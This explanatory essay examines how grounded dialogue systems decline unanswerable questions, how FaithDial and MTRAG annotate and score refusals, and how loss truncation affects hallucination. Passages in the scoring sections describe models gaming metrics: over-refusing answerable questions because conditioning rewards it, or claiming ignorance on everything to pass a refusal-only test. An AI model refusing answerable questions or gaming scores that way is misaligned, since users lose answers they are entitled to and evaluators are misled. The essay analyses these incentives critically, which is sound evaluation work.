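Often the source lacks the answer but the model learned it in training. FaithDial's rules forbid the wizard to use such knowledge. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) similarly recommends that a system tell the user it found no answer, without trying to produce one. The case for declining has four premises:

1. The user relies on the reply coming from the source.
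2. Nobody can check a remembered answer against the source, because the source doesn't contain it.
3. A reply that mixes remembered and sourced statements hides which ones the user can check.
4. A wrong answer that nobody can check does more harm than no answer.

If all four premises hold, the model should decline even when it is probably right. The second follows from the definition of an unanswerable question. An experiment that Nahar and colleagues cite offers some support for the third. In it, an AI-generated persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. People may therefore fail to notice where the supported information ends.

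The first premise is more doubtful. The organisation usually chose the source, while the passenger may not know it exists and may just want the right answer. The organisation still has a good reason to want every reply based on its documents, since it may have to honour what the chatbot promises. That reason is strong when the question is about fares or dog policies, but weak when it is about the capital of Portugal.

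The fourth premise depends on the stakes, which can also favour answering. Suppose a passenger types that someone on deck has collapsed. The notice doesn't cover first aid, but it would be absurd for the chatbot to reply only that the notice covers sailing times and bicycles. It should tell her to alert the crew and call for emergency help. An absolute rule against using memory is therefore too strong, even for a ferry company.

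A complete ban on background knowledge is also impossible because a model needs some to use the source, as in the São Paulo example. Dziri and colleagues let the wizard draw simple inferences, for example that a woman who drove to work every day for three years can drive.

The most serious objection is that the model could answer from general knowledge and clearly label the answer as such. The ferry chatbot might reply, "The notice doesn't mention dogs. Many ferries accept them on leads, but that is general knowledge and I can't confirm it for this route." This removes the problem in the third premise and openly admits the problem in the second, but it leaves open whether users pay attention to the label.

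The evidence on that is indirect. *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (2024) summarises two crowdsourcing experiments in which users found bias and missing viewpoints easier to detect than factual errors and invalid sources. It concludes that naming a source isn't enough and that systems should state explicitly where a reply may be inaccurate. This counts against a small "general knowledge" tag, but it arguably supports a full-sentence warning like the one in the ferry example. However, Nahar and colleagues' participants were less satisfied when they got no answer than when they got one they rated as less accurate, so a warning might not stop people from acting on a guess.

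For a company that is responsible for each reply, declining is the better default, except in emergencies. For a general assistant working from a user's document, a labelled answer often seems better, since the user may value both kinds of information. Current tests mostly don't allow for this difference. FaithDial restricts the wizard to the source. Under Naik and colleagues' grading prompt, the remark about other ferries would make the whole reply ungrounded, despite its label. A model can therefore lose marks for a reply that many users would prefer.

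### Related facts, hedges and invented details

A refusal can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. "The notice doesn't mention dogs, but bicycles travel free" passes the grading prompt, but people assume that whatever follows a question bears on it, so the passenger may conclude that dogs travel free too. FaithDial's third rule increases this risk because the wizard has to continue with the source even when the closest fact fits poorly. In one edited reply, the wizard avoids the problem by admitting that it has no specific rap artists to recommend, saying that it does have some history, and then mentioning the West African griot tradition as a precursor of rap. This makes the change of subject explicit, so readers are unlikely to take the griot tradition as a recommendation. If the ferry chatbot can't separate the bicycle rule from the question this clearly, it should leave the rule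 out.

A vague hedge such as "Dogs may be allowed, but policies can vary" is not an appropriate refusal, because it doesn't tell the passenger that the notice doesn't cover dogs, and it hints at a favourable answer. It is less clear whether such a hedge counts as a refusal at all. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the instructions to the judge model first exclude from refusals any reply that expresses uncertainty but still tries to answer. They later describe non-refusals as answers given without uncertainty or caveats, so a hedged answer fits neither description.

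In other cases the model refuses properly but then adds an invented answer: "The notice doesn't mention dogs. They travel free on the car deck." *MARO* (2026), which compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, puts such replies in a separate "hedge" category, based on an earlier concept of partial abstention in which a reply declines and then answers anyway. Under Naik and colleagues' rule, the invented sentence makes the entire reply ungrounded. That is the right result, because the passenger will probably act on the invented sentence, and the honest refusal before it may even make it more believable.

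A reply can also follow its refusal with an unsupported denial, as in "I do not have specific information. There is no dog policy on this route." *DeclineCraft* does not count such denials as abstentions. Most of the disagreements between its automatic judges involve replies that give the requested refusal sentence and then deny that the thing asked about exists. Software that only searches for the refusal sentence would count all of these replies as successes.

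## How refusals are annotated and scored

Annotators must read carefully to tell an honest refusal from one that adds invented information. FaithDial used ten annotators, whom Dziri and colleagues recruited in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Applicants had to answer 20 qualifying questions correctly. After a pilot round of about 60 tasks, the researchers dropped anyone whose work was poor. During the main round, a linguistics student checked about ten tasks per worker each day, and the researchers used software to detect replies that copied stretches of the source.

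### From an invented reply to an edited one

Each worker saw a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation with the wizard's source text and answered a fixed series of questions about each of the wizard's replies. The worker first judged whether the reply contained anything the source did not support. If it did, the worker recorded the kind of content (such as a personal experience, an opinion or an unsupported fact), whether something the seeker said had triggered it, and whether the source supported any of the reply. The worker then rewrote the reply using only facts from the source, in new words and in a way that responded to the seeker.

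If everything in the reply had support, the worker checked that the reply conveyed some content. A reply such as "That's nice" conveys none, so the worker had to add some. A reply with supported content still needed an edit if it ignored the seeker's question or was otherwise unhelpful.

The answers determine each reply's class in BEGIN, a five-class scheme for labelling how a reply relates to its source. To illustrate the classes with the ferry notice, suppose the passenger asks, "Do bicycles travel free?"

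| BEGIN label | Example reply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Yes, there's no charge for a bicycle." | The notice supports all of it |
| Hallucination | "I love cycling by the sea." | The notice supports none of it |
| Partial hallucination | "Yes, and there's a bike rack on deck." | The rack is invented |
| Generic | "Good question!" | It conveys no facts |
| Uncooperative | "A ferry leaves at 9:15." | It is true to the notice but ignores the question |

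Workers also labelled the speech acts in each of the wizard's replies using Verbal Response Modes (VRM), a scheme from linguistics. These acts include disclosure (sharing opinions, feelings or experiences, such as the original wizard's claim to love surfing), edification (giving objective information), asking a question and acknowledging what the other person said.

Neither scheme has a label for refusals. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), an earlier audit that used the same two schemes, lists "I'm not sure about that" and "Sounds good" as examples of generic replies, so a bare refusal gets the same label as small talk. FaithDial's form also had no question about whether the source answers the seeker. Workers had instructions to admit ignorance when it didn't, but the form did not record when they did so, which is presumably why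 a linguist later had to read a sample of dialogues to count the refusals.

Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the seeker's turns. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies, and by majority vote 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original conversations. These judges must have been lenient towards refusals. Based on the linguist's sample, roughly 15% of the wizard's replies in FaithDial are refusals, and almost all of them would fail the strict definition of faithfulness, yet only 5.6% of the checked replies failed.

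### Agreement beyond chance

A label that annotators can't agree on is a poor basis for a score. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, but it works for three or more annotators. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 for BEGIN labels and 0.61 for VRM labels, measured on 500 replies with three workers.

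These figures measure agreement on labels, because there is no simple way to measure whether two people's rewrites agree. The researchers argue that a worker who identifies speech acts reliably will generally also edit well. That is plausible, though a worker could reliably spot invented information and still replace it with a clumsy refusal. It is also unclear which replies the figures describe, because Dziri and colleagues report the same two kappas in their earlier audit of the unedited conversations, also from three workers and 500 replies. Both papers may be describing one exercise. Two linguists in that audit reached 0.89 and 0.78 on a smaller sample.

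For judging refusals, the researchers used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, the observed disagreement D_o is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same reply that differ. The expected disagreement D_e is the share that differ among all possible pairs of verdicts, regardless of which reply they belong to. Suppose three annotators judge whether each of five refusals from the ferry chatbot is appropriate:

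| Reply | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Each reply has three pairs of verdicts, for a total of 15 pairs. The verdicts differ in only two pairs, both on reply 3, so D_o = 2/15 ≈ 0.133. The table has eight yeses and seven noes. Of the 105 ways to pick two of the 15 verdicts, 8 × 7 = 56 give one of each, so D_e = 56/105 ≈ 0.533. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.133/0.533 = 0.75. Fleiss' kappa for the same table is 0.73 because its formula for chance agreement is slightly different.

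If replies 4 and 5 had received three yeses each, the annotators would still disagree on just two pairs, so the raw percentage of agreement would be the same. But with 14 yeses and one no, D_e would fall to 14/105 ≈ 0.133 and alpha to 0. Cara's single "no" could then be a random slip, and the table would contain no evidence that the annotators can tell good refusals from bad ones.

### Two hundred questions and one verdict

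Dziri and colleagues sampled 200 unanswerable questions from FaithDial's test data to see how models handle them. Three annotators judged whether each reply was appropriate, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.9.

The two models in the comparison scored 83.2% and 33.3%. These are probably shares of the 600 individual verdicts on each model, because neither percentage of 200 replies gives a whole number (33.3% of 200 is 66.6). If so, and if the alpha covers both models, expected disagreement (D_e) is about 0.49 and observed disagreement (D_o) is about 0.05. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs differ, so a D_o of 0.05 means they split on only about 7% of replies and were unanimous on the rest.

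That consistency is impressive, but annotators can agree on a bad criterion. If all three approved every reply that mentioned being a bot, alpha could reach 1. Dziri and colleagues don't print a detailed rubric for "appropriate", so it is unclear how the annotators treated a bare "I don't know", or an honest refusal followed by a barely relevant fact. The annotators may have applied the rules for FaithDial's wizard. Under those rules the bare refusal would fail, although many people would accept it.

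The single verdict also combines whether the model detected the gap with how well it worded the refusal. If the ferry chatbot's reply about dogs receives a "no", the chatbot may have invented a dog policy, or it may have detected the gap but phrased the refusal badly. A developer would fix these faults differently, but the score doesn't distinguish them. Annotators could have given two verdicts with little extra effort, one on whether the reply declines and one on whether it does so well.

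The test's most serious limitation is that it has no answerable questions. A model could score close to 100% by replying to everything with "I'm only a bot and don't know that, but did you know...", followed by a paraphrase of the source. It would frustrate users by claiming ignorance even when the paraphrase contained the answer. The test can therefore show that a model has stopped inventing answers to unanswerable questions, but not that it can distinguish them from answerable ones.

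### Searching for phrases and choosing the better reply

Using three annotators per reply soon becomes expensive. The cheapest alternative is to search replies automatically for phrases such as "I don't know". This works if the model has to use one fixed sentence, but FaithDial's wizard and the models trained on it decline in many ways. They write that it is "impossible for me to surf" or that "I am a bot so I can't be a paramedic", and a search for "I don't know" would miss both.

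A longer list of phrases would catch more refusals but also mistake some answers for refusals. In one MTRAG conversation, the user asks how many films Doctor Strange appears in. The human-written reference reply begins "I do not have an exact count" and then names several films. A search for "I do not have" would count this reply as a refusal, although it gives the user most of what the passages contain.

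Annotators can also judge by pairwise preference, choosing the better of two replies to the same question. Katsis and colleagues used this method to compare GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the human-written references. People find this easier than applying an absolute standard, but the result is only relative, so the preferred reply may just be the less harmful of two made-up answers.

How annotators rate refusals also depends on whether they can see the source. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people who had no source to consult were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals. Katsis and colleagues' annotators had the relevant passages, and on unanswerable questions they liked Llama least because it still gave answers. This is weak evidence, since at most seven of the 159 test items were unanswerable, but it suggests that preference data on refusals is of little use unless annotators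 can check the source.

### The "I don't know" judge

MTRAG uses GPT-4o-mini to detect refusals. The model receives the question and the reply, and labels the reply "yes" if it indicates that the question cannot be answered, "partial" if it answers only part of the question and acknowledges this, and "no" otherwise. One example in the prompt is a reply that declines to explain how to learn SQL without a course and offers help with NoSQL databases instead. The correct label is "yes" because the reply still declines to answer the question, even though it offers an alternative.

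The judge doesn't see the passages, so it can't tell whether a refusal is justified. Katsis and colleagues combine its label with the annotators' label for whether the question is answerable, and use the result to correct, or condition, the benchmark's other scores. If φ is a reply's ordinary score between 0 and 1, its conditioned score is

$$\phi' = \begin{cases} \phi & \text{question at least partly answerable, reply not a refusal} \\ 0 & \text{question at least partly answerable, reply a refusal} \\ 1 & \text{question unanswerable, reply a refusal} \\ 0 & \text{question unanswerable, reply not a refusal} \end{cases}$$

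A reply with the label "partial" does not count as a refusal here.

Suppose two ferry chatbots each get the same ten questions, two of them unanswerable, and a faithfulness metric gives sourced answers 0.8 and both refusals and invented answers 0.2. The first chatbot answers everything and averages (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.68. The second declines both unanswerable questions and, wrongly, one answerable question, so it averages (7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2)/10 = 0.62. Conditioning the score on whether each question is answerable reverses their order. The first chatbot's two invented answers now score 0, which lowers its average to 0.64. The second gets 0 for its wrong refusal and 1 for each justified one, so its average rises to (7 × 0.8 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.76.

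The value of 0.2 is realistic. On MTRAG's 55 unanswerable questions, the human-written references had an average faithfulness score of 0.18 before conditioning. GPT-4o scored 0.19 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.21, although both usually made up an answer. After conditioning, the references scored 0.87 and both models scored 0.20.

An average conditioned score on unanswerable questions is the share of replies that the judge labels refusals. The references' score of 0.87 therefore means that the judge labelled 48 of the 55 refusals. Either it missed some of the other seven, or those references didn't clearly decline. Katsis and colleagues report that the judge is over 97% accurate, but they measured this on replies from their human evaluation, where nearly all the questions were at least partly answerable. If only a few per cent of those replies were refusals, a judge that never detected any would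 have been about as accurate. The share of real refusals that the judge detects would be a better measure.

The same problem affects what Katsis and colleagues call answerability accuracy, the share of questions on which a model correctly either answers or declines. Mixtral 8x22B declined none of the 55 unanswerable questions, yet it scored 0.86, close to the best model's 0.89.

Conditioning also gives every detected refusal of an unanswerable question the full score of 1, however bad its wording. "I can't find anything about dogs, so call our pet desk on 555-0199" would get that score even if the pet desk didn't exist. FaithDial's annotators could have rejected such a reply.

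The rule creates an odd incentive too. Let p be the probability that a question is unanswerable, given what the model can tell. Declining earns p on average and answering earns (1 − p)φ, so declining is the better bet whenever

$$p > \frac{\phi}{1 + \phi}$$

The threshold depends on how high the ordinary score tends to be. One of MTRAG's scores measures overlap with the reference reply and the passages, and GPT-4o averages 0.48 on it for answerable questions, so declining has a higher expected score than answering once p exceeds 0.32. On another score, in which judge models grade the reply against the reference, GPT-4o averages 0.81 and the threshold is 0.45. Both thresholds are below 0.5, so a model can raise its expected score by refusing some questions that are probably answerable.

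### Do the judges agree with people?

Katsis and colleagues compared their automatic scores with annotators' pairwise preferences using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. The judge models that grade replies against the reference reached 0.33, the overlap score 0.24, and the faithfulness judge 0.01. The automatic scores agreed more with people's ratings of particular qualities, such as faithfulness or completeness, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.69. But those ratings cover only questions that were at least partly answerable, so they don't show how well the judges score refusals.

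The human ratings may be less reliable than they seem. Katsis and colleagues describe agreement among their annotators as very high, at 87% to 96%, but they don't correct it for chance. On the four-point scales, they count agreement if all three annotators give the same score, or if two do and the third is one point away. The average ratings were between 3.5 and 4.0. Under their rule, three annotators choosing at random between 3 and 4 would have 100% agreement.

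For MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found that correlations with human judgments stayed about the same or improved slightly. They also added a judge for underspecified questions, which checks whether the reply asks the user for the missing information. "I can't answer because I don't have your location" fails because it doesn't ask for the location. This judge was right on 77 of 80 replies (96.2%), which is encouraging, though the replies came from just two models.

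### Faults in a competition's labels and scores

IBM's *MTRAGEval*, the competition based on MTRAG and also called SemEval-2026 Task 8, ranked systems by the harmonic mean of their faithfulness, reference-grading and overlap scores. A single low score pulls this average down sharply. The organisers withheld the answerability labels, but teams could identify the unanswerable questions by the empty sources mentioned earlier. Bondarenko and colleagues calculate that their fixed reply to empty sources contributed about 0.23 of their overall score of 0.78, though they note that their system also slightly beat the best single model on answerable questions alone.

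Bondarenko and colleagues raise a subtler problem with the faithfulness score. It needs no reference reply, so any team can compute something like it before submitting and pick the candidate that scores best. Their own system similarly used GPT-4o-mini to choose the most faithful of seven models' replies. Compared with random choice, this raised faithfulness on answerable questions from 0.922 to 0.998, but the harmonic mean only from 0.760 to 0.785. They are unsure whether the gain reflects better replies or partial leakage of the test's own metric. The larger gain in faithfulness suggests at least some leakage.

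Selecting for faithfulness can also favour the wrong kind of reply. On underspecified questions, the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification, and the combined system scored slightly lower than the best single model (0.367 against 0.381). The ranking does not reflect this weakness because the organisers excluded the 78 underspecified questions.

Some of the reference replies are also wrong. Bondarenko and colleagues used several language models to check them against the passages and found that what they call a notable fraction were partly misleading or incorrect. One reference confused how long an IBM Cloud storage bucket keeps data with how long Watson Assistant does, so a system that read the passage correctly would have lost marks. The researchers don't say how many references were wrong, so it is hard to know how much the errors affected the results.

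A manual comparison of scores with replies showed that every metric sometimes ranked models in the wrong order, and that metrics based on shared words were especially noisy. A faithful reply could score badly because it lacked one key sentence, while the faithfulness judge could give too high a score to a reply that was consistent but missed the point. In the São Paulo example, the system replied only that the toolchain was available in that city. The judge scored this highly, although the reply does not correct the user's belief about South America.

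Bondarenko and colleagues also warn that published correlations between metric scores and human ratings may make the metrics look more reliable than they are. If a comparison includes both excellent and terrible systems, almost any metric will rank them correctly. Developers more often choose between two similar models, where the correlation may be much lower. In their own check, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the organisers' several judges, rising to 0.95 after conditioning. But conditioning sets many scores to exactly 0 or 1 under both sets of judges, which probably explains some of the rise, and neither figure involves a human rating.

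## Why imitation teaches models to invent, and what loss truncation changes

Fine-tuning usually means maximum-likelihood training, which makes a model copy faulty replies along with good ones. The loss on each reference reply is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, and training lowers the average loss over all replies, including those with invented answers.

Suppose ten passengers have asked the ferry chatbot about dogs. Nine of the reference replies admit that the notice doesn't mention dogs, and one claims that dogs travel free. To keep the arithmetic simple, let these be the only two replies the model can give, and let q be the probability of the invented one. The average loss is then −0.9 log(1 − q) − 0.1 log q, which gives (with natural logarithms):

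| q | Loss from the nine honest replies | Loss from the invented reply | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.230 | 0.325 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.691 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The loss is lowest when q is 0.1, the share of invented replies in the data. A model that invents once in a thousand replies has about the same loss as one that invents half the time, and a model that never invents has infinite loss. More data with the same mixture of replies would not change the best value of q.

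*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) explains this through the gradient, the direction and size of each training step. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the reply's probability divided by that probability, so a reply with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. This weight alone exaggerates the effect, because the gradient of a tiny probability is also tiny. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the net effect on a token's score, which is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A reference token with probability 0.001 therefore has about ten times the effect of one with probability 0.9. The model still learns most from the references to which it gives the lowest probability, including some that are invented.

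### Wizard of Wikipedia and the models that copied it

When Dziri and colleagues audited the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations while building FaithDial, they found that 71.4% of the wizard's replies contained hallucinations and only 20.9% were faithful. In their earlier audit, two linguists found hallucinations in 62.0% of 200 replies; 19.7% of the replies had no supported content, and 42.3% mixed supported and invented content. Crowdworkers found hallucinations in 74.4% of 4,000 replies. The crowdworkers were probably stricter, since chance alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap when a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points. About half of the hallucinations were disclosures, such as personal experiences and opinions.

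The same linguists then judged 200 replies from each of several models fine-tuned on these conversations. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, 19.2 points more than the wizards it imitated. Replies with no supported content made up 66.0% of its total, compared with 19.7% for the wizards, while mixed replies made up 15.2%, compared with 42.3%. GPT-2 often gave only a personal anecdote where a wizard would have added one to a fact from Wikipedia. One model, trained with control tokens to favour supported content, hallucinated less than the wizards, in 36.0% of its replies. However, 42.0% of its replies were faithful but uncooperative, mostly because they copied the source without regard to the conversation.

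Imitation alone should reproduce the wizards' rate of invention, so something else must have raised it. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes without testing them. One is that a model sees the human's earlier words in training but continues from its own in use, so one invented word can lead to another. Another is their use of nucleus sampling, which here chose each token from only the most probable ones that together reached 60% probability. They suspect that the most probable reply is often correct and that sampling leads away from it.

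Nucleus sampling could also raise the rate in the opposite way. If seven of ten reference replies to the dog question were inventions, a perfect imitator would give the invented opening a probability of 0.7. Because that alone exceeds 60%, the software would discard the honest opening and the chatbot would invent every time. Real replies have many more than two wordings, but the example shows how cutting off less probable tokens can make a chatbot always do what most of its reference replies do.

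Fine-tuning can also cause errors that have nothing to do with copying. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) study models that answer from memory, and count as a hallucination any wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning. They trained a model on up to a million made-up places, each assigned to a country. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by up to 39 points when the places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 points when they had random identifiers. Both versions trained the model equally to answer questions about unknown places, so copying that habit cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to interference between similar names inside the network. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the wizards' reference responses contain made-up facts, so imitation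 remains the obvious explanation there, but training on those facts could also do this kind of damage.

### A distance that tolerates outliers

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, set out to make training less sensitive to faulty references. They start from a different measure of how far a model is from its data, the total variation distance. For two probability distributions p and q over replies, it is

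$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| p(y) - q(y) \right|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no replies. If 20% of the reference replies about dogs are inventions and the model always gives the honest reply, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, whereas the log loss is infinite.

The lower this distance, the harder it is to tell the model's replies from human ones. Given one reply that is equally likely to come from a person or the model, the best possible judge identifies the source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% in this example.

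Training on this distance directly is difficult because it requires the true probability of each human reply, which nobody knows. One workaround is to train a second network as the judge. Kang and Hashimoto tested a model of this kind, and it scored close to zero on an estimate of how well its headlines could pass for human ones. They instead kept the ordinary loss and removed part of the data.

Their justification uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which equals the average log loss minus a constant that depends only on the data. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, is that TV² is at most ½KL. This is useless when the model gives some reference reply zero probability, since KL is then infinite. So let p_ref be the distribution of human replies and split it into a part to keep, p_t, and a fraction c to drop, q₁:

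$$p_{\text{ref}} = (1-c)\,p_t + c\,q_1$$

It follows that p_t − p_ref = c(p_t − q₁), so the kept part is at most c away from the full data in total variation. Distances obey the triangle inequality, and the model p̂ therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_t) + c$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives TV(p̂, p_t)² + 2c·TV(p̂, p_t) + c². Pinsker's inequality bounds the first term, and TV(p̂, p_t) in the middle term is at most 1, which leaves

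$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}})^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

In the example where 20% of replies are invented, dropping exactly those replies makes the KL term zero. The bound on squared TV is then 0.44, so TV is at most about 0.66. The true value is 0.2, so the bound is loose but finite.

TV never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if 2c + c² < 1. This is equivalent to (1 + c)² < 2, or c < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Above that, the bound no longer limits how far a model can be from the full data, even if the model fits the kept data perfectly.

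### The algorithm on ten examples

Nobody can search every possible way of dropping a fraction c of a large dataset, so Kang and Hashimoto drop the examples with the highest loss. Loss truncation has three steps:

1. Train on everything in the ordinary way. At the start of training all losses are high and say little about quality, and even a faulty reference can teach grammar.
2. Keep a running estimate of the 1 − c quantile of the losses, the value that separates the highest fraction c from the rest. The program re-estimates it every 10,000 examples.
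3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above that value to zero, so that it has no influence on the weights.

Suppose c = 0.2 and we have ten replies from the ferry chatbot's training data. After ordinary training, eight replies about sailing times and bicycles have losses of 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15. Two invented replies, one about dogs on leads and one that begins "I met my husband on the 9:15", have losses of 27 and 34. The average loss is 14.4, and the invented replies make up 42% of the total. The 0.8 quantile is between 15 and 27, so the program skips the two invented replies and trains on the other eight, whose average loss is 10.4.

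As training continues, the losses change and so does the cutoff. If the loss on the invented reply about dogs dropped to 14 while the loss on one of the bicycle replies stayed at 15, the program might start learning from the dog reply again and skip the bicycle reply. The algorithm never checks a reply against the notice, so it relies entirely on the model assigning lower probability to faulty replies than to sound ones.

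### What happened with headlines

That assumption held up fairly well for news headlines. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, which pairs headlines with the openings of articles, and found that 35% needed facts the text did not contain. One headline adds "Thursday" to a story about Microsoft that mentions no day. The headlines that needed outside facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of those with a loss above 40.

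They then trained a small network to write headlines, using ordinary training for 100,000 updates and truncation for another 100,000. Crowdworkers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article, with higher scores for better-supported headlines:

| Source of the headlines | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Truncation plus rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Human journalists | 3.63 |
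| Ordinary training, beam search | 3.51 |
| Ordinary training, plain sampling | 2.96 |

Beam search looks for a highly probable sequence of words. Rejection sampling here means generating many headlines and choosing at random from the most probable tenth. The human headlines score lower than the best system because many of them contain outside facts.

The improvement in factual accuracy was measured only for loss truncation combined with rejection sampling. The comparison doesn't include truncation alone or rejection sampling with an ordinarily trained model, so it doesn't show how much truncation contributed. Truncation alone improved an estimate of overall quality from 0.58 to 0.70, with a modest loss of variety (0.98 to 0.88). Adding rejection sampling cut variety to 0.12, which matters less for a chatbot that needs one good reply than for a system meant to sound human.

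The case for loss truncation rests on how it performs, because the theory guarantees little here. The main run used c = 0.6, and the algorithm defines c as the fraction to drop. By that definition, training skipped most of the headlines and the bound guaranteed nothing. If 0.6 was actually the fraction kept, training skipped 40%, which is close to the 35% of headlines that were faulty, but the bound still only limits total variation distance to 0.98.

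### When most replies are faulty

In dialogue, the first problem for loss truncation is the number of faulty replies. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 71.4% of replies are hallucinated. Even if truncation skipped only those replies, c = 0.2 would leave a hallucinated share of (0.714 − 0.2)/0.8, or 64%, in the remaining data. Getting it below half would require c of at least 0.43, which is already past the point where the bound becomes vacuous, and removing every hallucinated reply would require c = 0.714.

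Stopping at the earlier inequality avoids the empty bound. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, it becomes TV ≤ √(½KL) + c, which remains informative for any c below 1. But it guarantees closeness to what the wizards wrote, including their inventions. Since 71.4% of their replies are hallucinated, a model that never hallucinates has a TV distance of at least 0.714 from the wizards, while one that always does could be as close as 0.286. Because honest replies are the minority here, a measure designed to ignore outliers treats them as outliers.

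Faulty replies probably don't have higher loss, either, when they are so common. "I absolutely love to surf" should be quite predictable to a model trained on thousands of wizards who claim to love the topic. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test, which used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Earlier work cited in the paper found invented content in about 70% of these summaries, almost the same share as in Wizard of Wikipedia. After 5,000 steps of ordinary training, the researchers skipped the half of the summaries with the highest average loss. The resulting model was no more factual than one trained normally.

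Skipping individual tokens with high loss did improve factuality. Goyal and colleagues think it helped to work at the level of tokens because three or four wrong words in a twenty-word summary barely change its average loss. One reference summary gives a rugby player's first name, his league and the year his contract ends, none of which are in the article, and the training procedure skipped all three. But it still trained the model on some unsupported words that were predictable from the words before them. For example, it skipped "two" in "two-year contract" but not "year".

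About two fifths of the wizards' replies in the linguists' sample mix supported and invented content, so skipping tokens probably suits them better than skipping whole replies. Skipping tokens would help less with a reply that is entirely invented but uses familiar words.

### Which examples have high loss

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the assumption that faulty references have higher loss on five datasets of summaries and simplified texts. They called a reference faulty if it contained a name, date, number or medical term missing from the source. Before fine-tuning, faulty and clean references had about the same loss. After one pass through the data, the faulty ones had a higher average loss in all five datasets, but the groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly.

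One version of loss truncation used only names, dates, numbers and medical terms to choose which examples to skip. The table shows the percentage of model outputs that contained an unsupported term of these types.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| MedEasi (medical texts) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
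| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| XSum (news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

Ordinary loss truncation helped on every dataset, sometimes a lot, despite the overlap. It helped least on ASSET, where there was little to fix, and on XSum, where most references are faulty. The refined version worsened results on three datasets, and on Cochrane it also sharply reduced the outputs' overlap with the reference summaries.

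Flores and Cohan found that invented names in XSum had a slightly lower average loss than supported ones. Goyal and colleagues report the opposite for the same dataset, with models generally giving invented words lower probability. The difference may arise because Flores and Cohan started with a model already fine-tuned on XSum. If so, faulty references are hardest to detect in a model that has already learned to imitate them, and the first step of loss truncation trains the model on those references.

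Looking for names and numbers would also be a poor way to detect what the wizards invented, because about half of the hallucinations are personal disclosures like "I love to surf," which contains neither.

### Would honest refusals survive?

Loss truncation could make refusals worse. Wizards rarely admitted ignorance, so a model trained on their replies gives an honest refusal low probability, which means high loss. Because the algorithm skips examples with high loss, it could remove the only ones that show the model how to decline.

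Refusals were probably rare among the wizards' replies. In Dziri and colleagues' earlier audit, the generic class, which covers both bare refusals and small talk, made up only 5.3% of the replies in the linguists' sample. Refusals that continue with a fact from the source may fall in other classes, but the fact that so many had to be written into FaithDial suggests that they were uncommon too.

The inference that a rare refusal will have a high loss is weaker. If the model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.05, that adds only −log 0.05 ≈ 3 to the loss, whereas the gap between invented and supported headlines was nearly 14. The remaining words of a stock refusal are easy to predict once it has begun, so "I'm not sure about that" could well stay below the cutoff.

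Loss truncation is more likely to discard a longer, more helpful refusal, because a reply's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. Suppose the average loss per token is 1.5. A 25-token reply that explains what the notice covers and suggests asking the ferry company has a loss of 37.5, while "Yes, dogs travel free" has a loss of about 9. Truncation would then favour the invented answer and, among refusals, the curt ones. Averaging the loss over tokens, as Goyal and colleagues do, removes the effect of length, but unusual wording still raises the loss.

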